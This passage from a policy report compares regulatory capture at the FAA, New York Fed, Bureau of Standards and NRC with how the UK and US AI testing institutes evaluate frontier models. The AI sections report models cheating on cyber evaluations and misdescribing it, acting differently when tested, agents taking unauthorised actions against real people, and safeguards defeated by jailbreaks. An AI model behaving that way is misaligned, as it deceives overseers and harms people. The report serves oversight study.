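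A survey of the FAA's safety staff between October 2019 and February 2020 suggests that many thought this was normal. In the certification service, 56% of those who answered said outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the staff responded, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to take part. Most respondents (71%) said their immediate manager supported safety, so their complaint was mostly with people higher up.

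Boeing's designees felt pressure from the company. In a survey that Boeing ran in 2016, at the height of work on the MAX, 39% of the designees who responded reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The Senate Commerce Committee heard from a General Electric employee who had to test the company's engines on the FAA's behalf while also preparing them to pass. His position was like that of the auditors in Gujarat whom polluting plants chose and paid, except that the auditors worked for separate firms.

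The pressure continued after the crashes, even though the MAX was under close scrutiny by then. The original assumption that pilots would react to an MCAS failure in four seconds had proved dangerous, so the FAA ran simulator tests to measure their reaction times. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, Boeing "inappropriately influenced" those tests too.

### The defence of delegation

The Special Committee called delegation appropriate and effective, and warned that dismantling it could make flying more dangerous. Its main evidence was the safety record. Deaths on US airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in the 1996 fiscal year to 0.6 in 2019. US airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, when they ran more than ten million flights a year.

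This exceptional record counts against the view that delegation is reckless, but the figures make the system look better than it was in two ways. The 1996 fiscal year was unusually bad, because the crashes of a ValuJet and a TWA airliner killed 340 people. And both MAX crashes fell in the 2019 fiscal year, but that year's rate excludes the 346 deaths because they happened on foreign airlines. The rate measures how safely American airlines fly, which also depends on pilots, maintenance and air traffic control. It is a much weaker measure of how well the FAA certifies new designs, and most of the aircraft flying in those years had designs that it certified before 2009, when the company-run programme was fully in place.

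The 787 was one of the first big tests of that programme. Aviation authorities grounded the plane in January 2013 after batteries caught fire on two aircraft. Accident investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire and that the FAA had failed to notice. The House committee argues that the good record made Boeing and the FAA complacent and led them to treat an aircraft that complied with the rules as safe.

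The Special Committee also asked experts whether treating the MAX as an entirely new aircraft, rather than as a new version of the 737, would have made it safer, and they consistently said no. This may well be right, since the FAA would still have learned about MCAS from Boeing. But the committee described its own work as collaborative rather than investigatory and relied heavily on conversations with the FAA, manufacturers and trade associations. That approach was well suited to learning how certification was supposed to work, but not to finding out what people had kept from each other.

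The Special Committee found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process. The Department of Transportation inspector general's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* also found this. The House committee agreed that the aircraft was compliant, but took its two crashes as proof that the process itself was broken. The inspector general did not go that far, but judged that Boeing's delegation programme did not make its designees independent enough.

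A researcher could partly settle the question with FAA records. When the FAA finds a dangerous fault in an aircraft already in service, it issues a binding order to correct it. If delegation is harmful, parts approved by designees should lead to more of these orders than similar parts approved by FAA engineers. The comparison would have to allow for the FAA's policy of reviewing the riskiest parts itself, which would make its engineers look worse than they are.

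### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act kept delegation but tried to loosen manufacturers' control over designees. The FAA must now approve each designee a company chooses, and it provides advisers whom designees can consult. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The lack of such a requirement had let Boeing withhold its simulator result. The FAA must also review the assumptions behind a critical design feature before it delegates approval of that feature.

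Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that the act raised the penalties for putting undue pressure on designees. Earlier penalties had been small. Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases that included allegations of such pressure. It had paid $12 million in a broader settlement in 2015, having made gross profits of more than $80 billion in the period when most of the violations took place. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, these sums hardly changed what the company stood to gain from a favourable report.

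In February 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress reported on the reforms at Boeing. It found that a reorganisation had left managers fewer chances to interfere with designees or punish them, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the order of layoffs. It would be hard to expect much more while the company remains the employer, because Congress can forbid a manufacturer to pressure its staff, but it is hard to prove that a small raise was meant as punishment.

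The rule that let MCAS through has been slow to change, even after two crashes and several official inquiries. The inspector general made 14 recommendations in 2021, and the FAA accepted all of them. Gates reported that the agency expected to need almost five years for many of them, because it wanted to coordinate with foreign regulators. The Department of Transportation OIG lists two as still open. One is to update the rule on how the FAA assesses changes to existing aircraft, the subject where its ignorance had mattered most, so that the rule deals properly with new technology in old designs.

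### Examiners inside the banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor and former banker, to find out why the New York Fed's examiners had not seen the danger. The New York Fed supervises several of the largest American banks and stationed teams of examiners in them. Beim got free access to the staff and agreed in exchange to keep the results secret.

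Beim interviewed dozens of employees in 2009 and concluded that the biggest obstacle was the New York Fed's own culture, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014). Staff had become too cautious and deferred too much to the banks. Examiners were also afraid to contradict their bosses, whose push for consensus watered down the examiners' findings.

Kwak's theory of cultural capture explains examiners' deference to banks well enough, since an examiner who sits in a bank every day hears its side of every argument. The demand for consensus can also weaken warnings, even when no examiner wants to please the bank. If two of ten examiners see a serious problem but the team must agree on a single view, its report will probably mention only a minor concern. Some of the best warnings come from a minority, and an office can lose them because colleagues are being polite to each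 other.

Beim recommended hiring expert examiners who were not afraid to speak up, and encouraging them to do so. The New York Fed brought in more specialists. In 2010, Congress gave the Federal Reserve more power over large financial firms, with no guarantee that the culture Beim had described would change first.

One of the new specialists was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer whom the New York Fed hired in 2011 and assigned to Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest, refused to soften that finding, and lost her job after seven months. The New York Fed denied that the finding was the reason, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. Segarra had secretly recorded many hours of meetings, and journalists published extracts in 2014. In them, supervisors discussed the bank with a deference much like the one Beim had described five years earlier.

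The recordings prompted a Senate hearing that November, at which both Dudley and Beim testified (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 113-570*, 2014). Hockett (2014), a law professor who had worked in the New York Fed's legal department, discussed possible shortcomings in how the New York Fed had carried out recommendations such as Beim's. The day before the hearing, the Federal Reserve's board in Washington had announced a review of whether dissenting views reached the people who made decisions about the largest banks. Over the same period, the board moved more of those decisions from New York to a committee that it led. Examiners could then keep their detailed knowledge of a bank while people who did not work beside its staff made the final judgment.

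Beim relied on interviews in one office, so his report cannot show that the New York Fed was more deferential than other regulators or that deference made the crisis worse. Segarra's recordings cover only one examiner's dispute over one bank, but they suggest that hiring people who will speak up achieves little if their managers still want agreement. The secrecy probably helped Beim get honest answers, but it also kept outsiders from asking what the New York Fed had done about the report until it came out in 2011.

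### The battery additive AD-X2

The National Bureau of Standards (now NIST, which houses the American AI testing centre) faced pressure from its own government. In the early 1950s Jess Ritchie, a Californian businessman, sold a powder called AD-X2 that was supposed to prolong the life of car batteries. The bureau tested it for two agencies that dealt with fraud, the Post Office and the Federal Trade Commission, and found it worthless. But many of Ritchie's customers were satisfied with the powder, and several senators sympathised with him.

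The bureau belonged to the Commerce Department, which Sinclair Weeks came to lead when a new administration took office in January 1953. Within weeks he forced the bureau's director, Allen Astin, to resign. Weeks complained that the bureau ignored "the play of the marketplace", meaning that customers who kept buying the powder were better judges of it than a laboratory. At his request, the Post Office also suspended an order that had stopped Ritchie's company from doing business by mail.

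Scientists around the country protested, and many at the bureau threatened to leave. Weeks let Astin stay, at first temporarily and then permanently. The National Academy of Sciences appointed a committee to examine the bureau's tests, and later that year the committee confirmed that the tests were sound and that AD-X2 had no merit. Astin remained director until 1969.

The bureau had enough skill and did not depend on Ritchie for information or favours. It also survived partly because others could check its evidence. Anyone could buy a packet of AD-X2 and a few batteries and repeat the experiment, so the academy could settle the matter within months. If a minister disliked a report on an unreleased AI model, outside scientists could not check it unless the developer gave them the model too, and without it they could defend the testers only on trust.

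Even after Astin returned, the Post Office dropped its order against the company, and the Federal Trade Commission later dismissed its own complaint about the advertising. The bureau could establish that the powder did nothing, but other officials decided what to do about it. The affair became famous because Weeks acted so openly. A minister who quietly cut the budget for testing consumer products might have met much less resistance.

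### Nuclear inspectors who have to move on

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors permanently on site at nuclear plants. It began the practice in the late 1970s and extended it after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A plant usually has at least two resident inspectors, who walk through the plant, watch tests of safety equipment, attend meetings and read the staff's reports of problems. The law requires the plant's owner to let them in immediately and give them an office, so inspectors don't risk losing access if they write a harsh report.

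The NRC wants inspectors to have the knowledge that comes from being at a plant every day, but worries that they will lose their objectivity. It therefore limits a posting at one site to seven years and restricts inspectors' social ties with plant employees. The inspectors are government employees, and their next posting depends on the NRC rather than the plant. At Boeing, by contrast, the FAA's representatives stayed on the company's payroll indefinitely.

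Each plant has its own equipment, history and habits, and an inspector who has to leave because of the limit takes away much of what they know about them. The limit also makes the job harder to fill, because inspectors' families have to move. The NRC lengthened the limit from five years to seven in the late 1990s, which let it use inspectors' knowledge of a plant for longer.

Staggering inspectors' terms can reduce the loss. If a plant has two inspectors who each stay seven years, and the second arrives three and a half years after the first, one of them will always know the plant well. But inspectors often leave before the limit to take a promotion, so a plant can end up with two newcomers. A testing institute that assigned two specialists to each developer could stagger their terms the same way.

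It is unclear whether seven years is the right limit. The NRC tracks how experienced its resident inspectors are and how often they move, which shows whether the limit is reducing expertise but not whether it keeps inspectors objective. The study of medical device factories might suggest a much shorter limit, but its investigators only visited, while a resident inspector can go to any part of the plant on any day.

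In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The plant had resident inspectors throughout the years the hole was growing. A few months earlier, NRC staff had considered making the plant shut down by the end of 2001 to look for cracks, but let it run until February. The agency's inspector general found that the cost of a shutdown to the owner had influenced the staff in large part. The officials who made that decision worked away from the plant, and the limit on postings did not apply to them.

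### Why the causes are hard to separate

On the 737 MAX, the FAA had too few experienced engineers, depended on Boeing's account of the aircraft and had managers who sometimes took the company's side. Because these problems occurred together, the case cannot show how much each contributed. With twice as many engineers, the FAA might still have ignored MCAS, because Boeing had not marked it as significant. If Boeing had disclosed the ten-second result and an engineer had objected, a manager might still have overruled the objection.

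The other cases are somewhat easier to interpret because fewer things went wrong. At the New York Fed, examiners had access to the banks and some saw the problems, so Beim could reasonably blame how the office treated disagreement. At the Bureau of Standards, the tests were right and the staff stood by them, so political pressure is the only plausible reason for Astin's removal. But neither case shows how common its problem is, since few people investigate an agency where an examiner spoke up and the manager listened.

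Each remedy also works only against particular problems. Staggered postings can keep an inspector from growing too close to a plant, but they would not have protected Astin from Weeks. A legal duty to disclose test results would have helped the FAA but not Segarra, whose dispute was with people who had already heard the evidence. The Bureau of Standards was independent of industry, but this did not protect it from its own minister, who could dismiss the director without finding any fault in the tests.

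## What access to models has taught government institutes

The Federal Aviation Administration missed the danger in the 737 MAX partly because it relied on Boeing to describe the aircraft. The British and American AI testing institutes can run developers' models themselves, so they may learn things the developers haven't told them. Their publications since 2024 show some of what they have learned, though AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

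### The access agreements

In August 2024 the American institute signed its first access agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* explains that each company would provide its major new models before and after release, and that the institute planned to suggest safety improvements in return. That December it published the results of a test of OpenAI's o1 model that it had carried out with its British counterpart before the model's release, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

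The Trump administration kept both agreements but renegotiated them to match the commerce secretary's instructions and the government's AI Action Plan. They were still in effect in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. That month CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The new agreements also cover testing before and after release. According to NIST, they let staff from other agencies take part and allow tests on classified systems.

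AISI's access depends on broader agreements between the British government and the companies. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), by AISI's director, lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere as developers whose agreements commit them to working with the institute. A separate partnership with Google DeepMind covers shared data and joint publications. In May 2026, AISI and CAISI announced collaborations with Microsoft on the same day.

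AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, explains that staff use an API, an interface for sending requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. Developers do not usually give AISI a copy of the model. Staff sometimes get access before release, or to a version with different safeguards from the public one. They often cannot train the model further, although AISI asked for this ability in 2024.

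Companies have given the institutes deeper access to their safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving AISI unreleased safeguards, models without some of their protections, internal policy documents and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor users. OpenAI also switched off individual protections so that AISI could test the others separately. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both institutes similar access, along with details of how its safeguards worked and their known weaknesses. At critical times, Anthropic and the institutes were in touch every day.

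*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses a three-level scale for outside access. With black-box access, testers see only the model's answers. With grey-box access, they also see some of its internal workings or can train it further. With white-box access, they see everything, including the training data. AISI's access to closed models seems to fall between black-box and grey-box. The institute knows much more about how some developers protect their models than about how they build them.

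### Money and staff

AISI has roughly 100 employees and £360 million of government backing, while CAISI will receive about $10 million this year, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI's £360 million appears to cover several years. Its annual funding is £66 million, or about $88 million at the article's exchange rate, which is roughly nine times CAISI's.

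CAISI can borrow specialists from other agencies, so it can do more than its budget alone would allow. But those specialists have other jobs, and a small permanent team still has to design the tests and interpret the results.

AISI pays staff other than senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, yet the Star reports that many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to work there. It also reports that some call their time in government a "tour of duty", which implies that they expect to leave. An agency can lose its capacity quickly when staff leave, as happened when thrift supervisors resigned rather than move to Dallas.

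Both institutes recruit from developers. AISI's staff include former OpenAI and Google employees. One of the American institute's first hires was Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, who helped invent a widely used method of training models with human feedback, according to Frazier, Knight and Patja (2025), in *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models*. In 2026 Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, became head of CAISI but was reportedly pushed out after four days, according to Axios.

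Recruits from AI companies bring knowledge that the access agreements don't provide. Someone who has trained frontier models at a company knows roughly how it is done, even if the company won't explain how it trained its latest model. That knowledge goes out of date, so an institute that relies on it has to keep hiring.

### Comparing models across companies

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests on more than 30 models. The table shows how far the best models and safeguards had progressed.

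| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks suited to a person with up to three years' experience | Under 9% completed, late 2023 | 50% completed, 2025 |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% completed, late 2023 | Over 40% completed, mid-2025 |
| Simplified tasks involved in a model copying itself to other computers | Under 5% completed, early 2023 | Over 60% completed, summer 2025 |
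| Expert time needed to defeat safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, on a model released six months later |

AISI also measured how much models help people without scientific training. The odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure for recovering a virus were 4.7 times higher for participants who used a frontier model than for those who used only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If, for example, 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the success rate in the model group would have been about 54%.

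Developers run similar tests on their own models, so they probably knew some of this already. But a developer cannot test a rival's unreleased model or switch off a rival's safeguards. AISI could compare companies, and it found that simple, publicly available attacks worked on some recent models, while the safeguards on others withstood expert attacks for hours. This would help a regulator decide whether to rely on voluntary safeguards, since it implies that some companies could do much better with methods that others already use.

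More capable models were not reliably better protected. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097). It would therefore be a mistake to write a rule that assumes safeguards will improve as models become more capable.

AISI did not name the models or companies in its results. Officials who want to know which company has weak safeguards must ask AISI privately, and outsiders cannot check whether a company improved after a poor result. AISI planned to publish regular editions, but its list of publications did not include a second one as of late October 2026.

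### Checking a developer's claim about Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks around the world. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes how some people thought the company was exaggerating. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model, and published its own results six days after the announcement.

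AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

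With only ten attempts, a model whose true success rate was anywhere from about 11% to 60% could plausibly succeed three times. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts a month later. Some of that rise could be luck, but the newer version also finished a second simulation, which no model had completed before.

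These results supported Anthropic's claim that Mythos was unusually good at attacking computers, but did not show that it was as dangerous as the announcement might suggest. AISI explained that its simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system. An official with only Anthropic's account would have had to trust the company's claims about the model's ability and might not have known to ask about defences.

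### Finding out that models cheat

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked in its cyber tests sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for the answer or attacking the computer that ran the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. An AI monitor counted the attempts and may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher.

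Other researchers had already caught models cheating. AISI added a comparison across developers and found that more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less. It also found that asking models about their cheating was unreliable, because they did not always acknowledge it and described it as wrong less than half the time.

Rule-writers need this kind of practical knowledge. AISI has its staff read the records of each published evaluation because scores alone don't reveal cheating. A good rule might require developers to do the same, but an agency that had never run such tests might not know this was necessary.

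### Assessing Chinese models

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026. They published the results a week after the model's release and a few days before Moonshot planned to let people download its files. In the table, "step reached" is the average step reached in The Last Ones, and the success rate is for a public set of 41 tasks about exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The figures come from NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

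| Model | Step reached, out of 32 | Success rate on browser flaws |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model | 11 | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 32% |
| Most capable American models | 28.5 | Significantly higher |

Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on the 41 browser tasks, whereas the best American models did on about 20. But it finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. The first model to finish it, only three months earlier, was Mythos, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release to the public. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

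Testers could get these results without Moonshot's cooperation, but they relied on American companies to switch off their models' safeguards. Otherwise, refusals would have lowered the American models' scores and made the Chinese model seem closer to them in capability than it was.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open-weight models lagged closed models by four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months AISI had found for most of 2025. The open-weight models were also much cheaper to use. One long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models in the comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore afford more attempts with the open-weight models, which a regulator who looked only at ability would miss.

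### What developers fixed

CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI's staff first thought an attacker couldn't use the flaws, but then found a way to combine them with an attack on the AI itself. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. AISI's work on biological misuse led to more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by changing its product, its policy enforcement and how it trains its filters.

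Anthropic fixed weaknesses that the institutes found. In one case it redesigned part of its safeguards, because a fix for a single attack would have left them vulnerable to similar ones. This suggests the testers taught the company something about its own design.

NIST cites both companies' accounts as evidence of CAISI's value. But the companies had a reason to present the collaboration as a success, and neither mentions a weakness that it chose not to fix. OpenAI does report AISI's view that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger. The increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* also fits this view, although AISI did not name the two models, and companies were adding protections for other reasons too.

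The repairs have made attacks harder but not impossible. By the end of 2025, AISI had defeated the safeguards of every system it had tested. In 2026, its staff needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star.

### What testers still cannot see

Developers do not tell AISI's researchers how they train their leading models, which makes a high score harder to interpret. Christina Knight, a former adviser at the American institute, explained to Frazier and colleagues that a model whose training data includes the answers to a test may get every question right and then do poorly on a new test with similar questions. AISI reduces this risk by keeping many of its tests private, but it still cannot tell whether a developer trained a model on very similar tasks.

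AISI's tests can only partly inform rules about how models are developed. AISI thinks that differences in how often models cheat depend heavily on how developers trained them. If that is right, a rule about training might reduce cheating, but the tests can't show which training methods to require.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The AI Security Institute (AISI) searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for sandbagging, in which a model does badly on purpose. It found no sandbagging, but a few models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. The search relied on what models wrote while they worked, so it could have missed a model that held back without writing about it. In a study of three Anthropic models, AISI also found no deliberate sabotage of safety research, but warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident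 of success.

Scores also depend on the testers' effort. In one experiment, AISI staff spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools they gave a model, and its success rate on cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. A determined criminal could do the same work, so the result of a quick test is better understood as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

Results go out of date quickly too. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, and the next models exceeded even that rate, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The revision raised the implied yearly growth from about 2.8-fold to about 5.9-fold.

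In December 2025 the *Frontier AI Trends Report* said that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks. Four months later, Mythos completed one. The rules on boilers, diesel cars and telephone equipment came years after the tests that informed them. An AI rule written that slowly would describe models no longer in use. A rule could instead require developers to pass whatever tests the agency considers current. Such a rule would stay useful for longer, but only if the agency kept its skilled staff.

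### The costs of letting testers in

Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks of giving outsiders access to a closed model:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities from its answers
- tampering with it
- discovery of ways around its safeguards
- accidental leaks
- stolen passwords
- access that continues after the test should have ended

Deeper access allows better testing but carries greater risks. Recommended limits include giving testers only the access they need, and only for as long as they need it.

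Google supported the study, which draws on three workshops and interviews involving 39 experts. A developer has an interest in emphasising the dangers of outside access, although the study's stated purpose was to make more of it possible. The study considered private evaluators and independent researchers, not government regulators. A government institute may be better at protecting secrets, especially if it can test on classified systems, but one with access to several companies' unreleased models is also a more attractive target for spies.

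Testing a model can itself cause harm. In July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's cyber tests took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet, though AISI found no resulting harm (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). Agencies that test dangerous abilities therefore need expertise in containing models as well as measuring their abilities.

### How much of this needs privileged access

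Some of the institutes' findings came from models that anyone could use, while others depended on help from developers.

| Finding | Access it required |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months | Released models |
| Kimi K3 trails the best American models | Released Chinese models, and American models with safeguards off |
| How models reason when they cheat | The model's full written reasoning, which AISI did not get for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 |
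| Mythos can attack a simulated company network | An unreleased model |
| Weaknesses in new safeguards | Unreleased safeguards and internal documents |

Testers can learn most of the basic skills without privileged access. They can write tasks, build simulated networks, mark answers and catch cheating using any capable model. Open-weight models also allow some research that an API doesn't, because staff can examine and change the model's internal workings, as AISI does. An agency with no access from developers could still train good testers on models only about half a year behind the frontier.

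Studying last winter's models may be enough for some rules. An official deciding how developers should check for cheating, or how many attempts a test should include, can learn from them. Older models would be less useful when abilities jump suddenly. AISI warned that its estimate of how far open-weight models lag could not predict whether they would match the recent advances of Mythos and GPT-5.5.

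Outsiders can find weaknesses in safeguards too. Italian academics used poetry to get bomb-related instructions out of a model, according to The Star. But companies ban users who keep attacking their products. OpenAI suspended those bans for AISI and gave it information that real attackers would not have, which helped it find more weaknesses. An ordinary criminal would struggle to find some of these, so a regulator should not assume that they are all equally urgent dangers to the public.

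Privileged access is hardest to replace in the weeks before a release, when a developer can still change the model or delay it. In September 2026, Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before launch (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). AISI's staff still knew how to test such a model, but they could not find problems before customers began using it.

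## How independent the AI testing institutes are

Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI in September 2026, apparently because the White House had asked developers to let American agencies test new models first. AISI's independence therefore depends on a foreign government as well as on developers and its own ministers.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) sets three conditions for independent testing. Testers must be able to reach and report their own conclusions without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their resources, to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time. An institute that publishes freely about this year's models but cannot get access to next year's fails the third condition.

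### What developers control

Developers can withhold their next model from AISI and CAISI, and they see AISI's results early. According to The Star, AISI's red team gives its findings to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. This is responsible, since publishing a working attack before the company can fix it would help criminals, but it also gives the company time to dispute the wording or prepare a reply.

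It is harder to tell whether developers can stop AISI from naming them. AISI named Anthropic and OpenAI models in its work on cheating, which probably brought both companies unwelcome publicity. But its *Frontier AI Trends Report* did not name the companies with weak safeguards. The terms for other outside testers can be just as unclear. Adan and colleagues studied AI and cloud companies' programmes for giving researchers free access, and found that none of the commercial programmes disclosed its rules on what researchers may publish.

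AISI may have good reasons to withhold a chatbot's name. In May 2026 its staff got a recipe for anthrax out of a chatbot by sending it thousands of automated prompts. The New York Times described the test but agreed not to name the chatbot, for safety reasons. That reason no longer applies once the company has fixed the fault. If AISI still withheld the name months after the fix, it would look more like it was protecting the company's reputation.

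AISI has found safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. This is unwelcome to developers, but it does little harm to any one of them, because customers can't use it to choose a safer competitor. A ranking of companies by the strength of their safeguards would be a much harder test of AISI's independence.

AISI's publications show that developers don't control everything it says. But AISI keeps much of its research private, so readers can't tell from the publications how much it leaves out. Even if it were suppressing the findings developers disliked most, its publications might look much as they do now.

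### Money and careers

Developers had some part in AISI's creation. The Star traces the institute to a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who said that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected. Because AISI cannot license or ban models, it is not much use for keeping out rivals, which is the motive Stigler's theory would lead us to suspect. Sunak's stated aim was to stop companies from assessing their own models.

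Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-founded AISI and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining the institute, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and nearly $900 billion by May 2026. Ignoring the effect of any new shares, a $100,000 stake at the start of 2023 would have grown to about $22.5 million.

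The sale removed Hogarth's financial interest in a company that AISI tests, but not any friendships or shared outlook, which matter more in Kwak's theory of cultural capture. Testers who come from developers may own shares too. Requiring them all to sell would reduce conflicts of interest but make it harder to recruit people who already take a large pay cut to join.

Developers also fund some research that AISI organises. In July 2025 the British government announced the Alignment Project, an AISI-led fund for research into keeping AI systems under human control, and listed Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business among its backers. The fund pays outside researchers rather than AISI's testers, so a donor could not easily use it to influence a test, but it gives AISI another reason to stay on good terms with the donors.

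Both institutes hired from developers, and the American institute's first director joined Anthropic after leaving in 2025. That move alone doesn't show that the prospect of a job affected any test. Former testers can also criticize developers. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, said in October 2026 that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

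Two people are too few to show a pattern. A useful study would cover every tester who left and compare how they treated their future employers with how they treated other companies, as Tabakovic and Wollmann did with patent examiners. Researchers would need the institutes' private reports, because a tester might have been lenient toward a company only in work that AISI never published.

### The White House request

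Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Two days later, Politico revealed the White House's request to both companies. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official confirmed the story the next day.

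The administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. This makes some sense, because a model that is good at finding software flaws could find them in government systems, and each extra organisation with early access adds to the risk of a leak. But the delay also hurt Americans, because AISI had helped both companies repair their safeguards before earlier releases and could not do so for a model it received late.

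An American official also gave a simpler reason for the policy: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic would have found it hard to refuse, because earlier in the year the US government had blocked it from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request. According to Butcher, the change followed private lobbying by Narayan, the British AI minister, and restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) adds that representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions.

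The interruption is usually said to have lasted 17 days, counted from Politico's report to the Telegraph's. It was actually longer, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 earlier in September. AISI could test the models released on 22 September once they were on sale, but by then customers were using them. Mythos 5.1 was available only to selected American organisations, so AISI could not test it even as a customer.

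Britain doesn't seem to have won back access by promising to be less critical. The day after the Telegraph's story, Narayan was due to give a speech warning that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. But the reversal only restored the earlier arrangement, in which AISI gets a model if both the developer and the White House agree, and the White House could make the same request about any future model.

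### Designing a test and being able to run it

During the dispute AISI still had its staff, questions and computers, but not the newest models. Adan and colleagues distinguish design authority, which is control over what to test, how to test it and how to score the results, from infrastructure authority, which is control over the computing power, data, money and access to models that a test needs. Testers have full infrastructure authority only if nobody else can withdraw these resources at will.

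Combining the two gives four situations:

| | Testers control the means | Others control the means |
|---|---|---|
| **Testers control the design** | Constrained independence | Dependent innovation |
| **Others control the design** | Execution without design | Extractive collaboration |

The first is "constrained" because testers who control both can still run short of money or staff.

Adan and colleagues used the framework to study three joint exercises that an international network of AI institutes held in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. They recorded what each of the ten members did in each exercise. For each member, the table shows the number of exercises in which the published reports describe that member doing each kind of work.

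| Institute | Any recorded role | Led or designed new parts | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Australia | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
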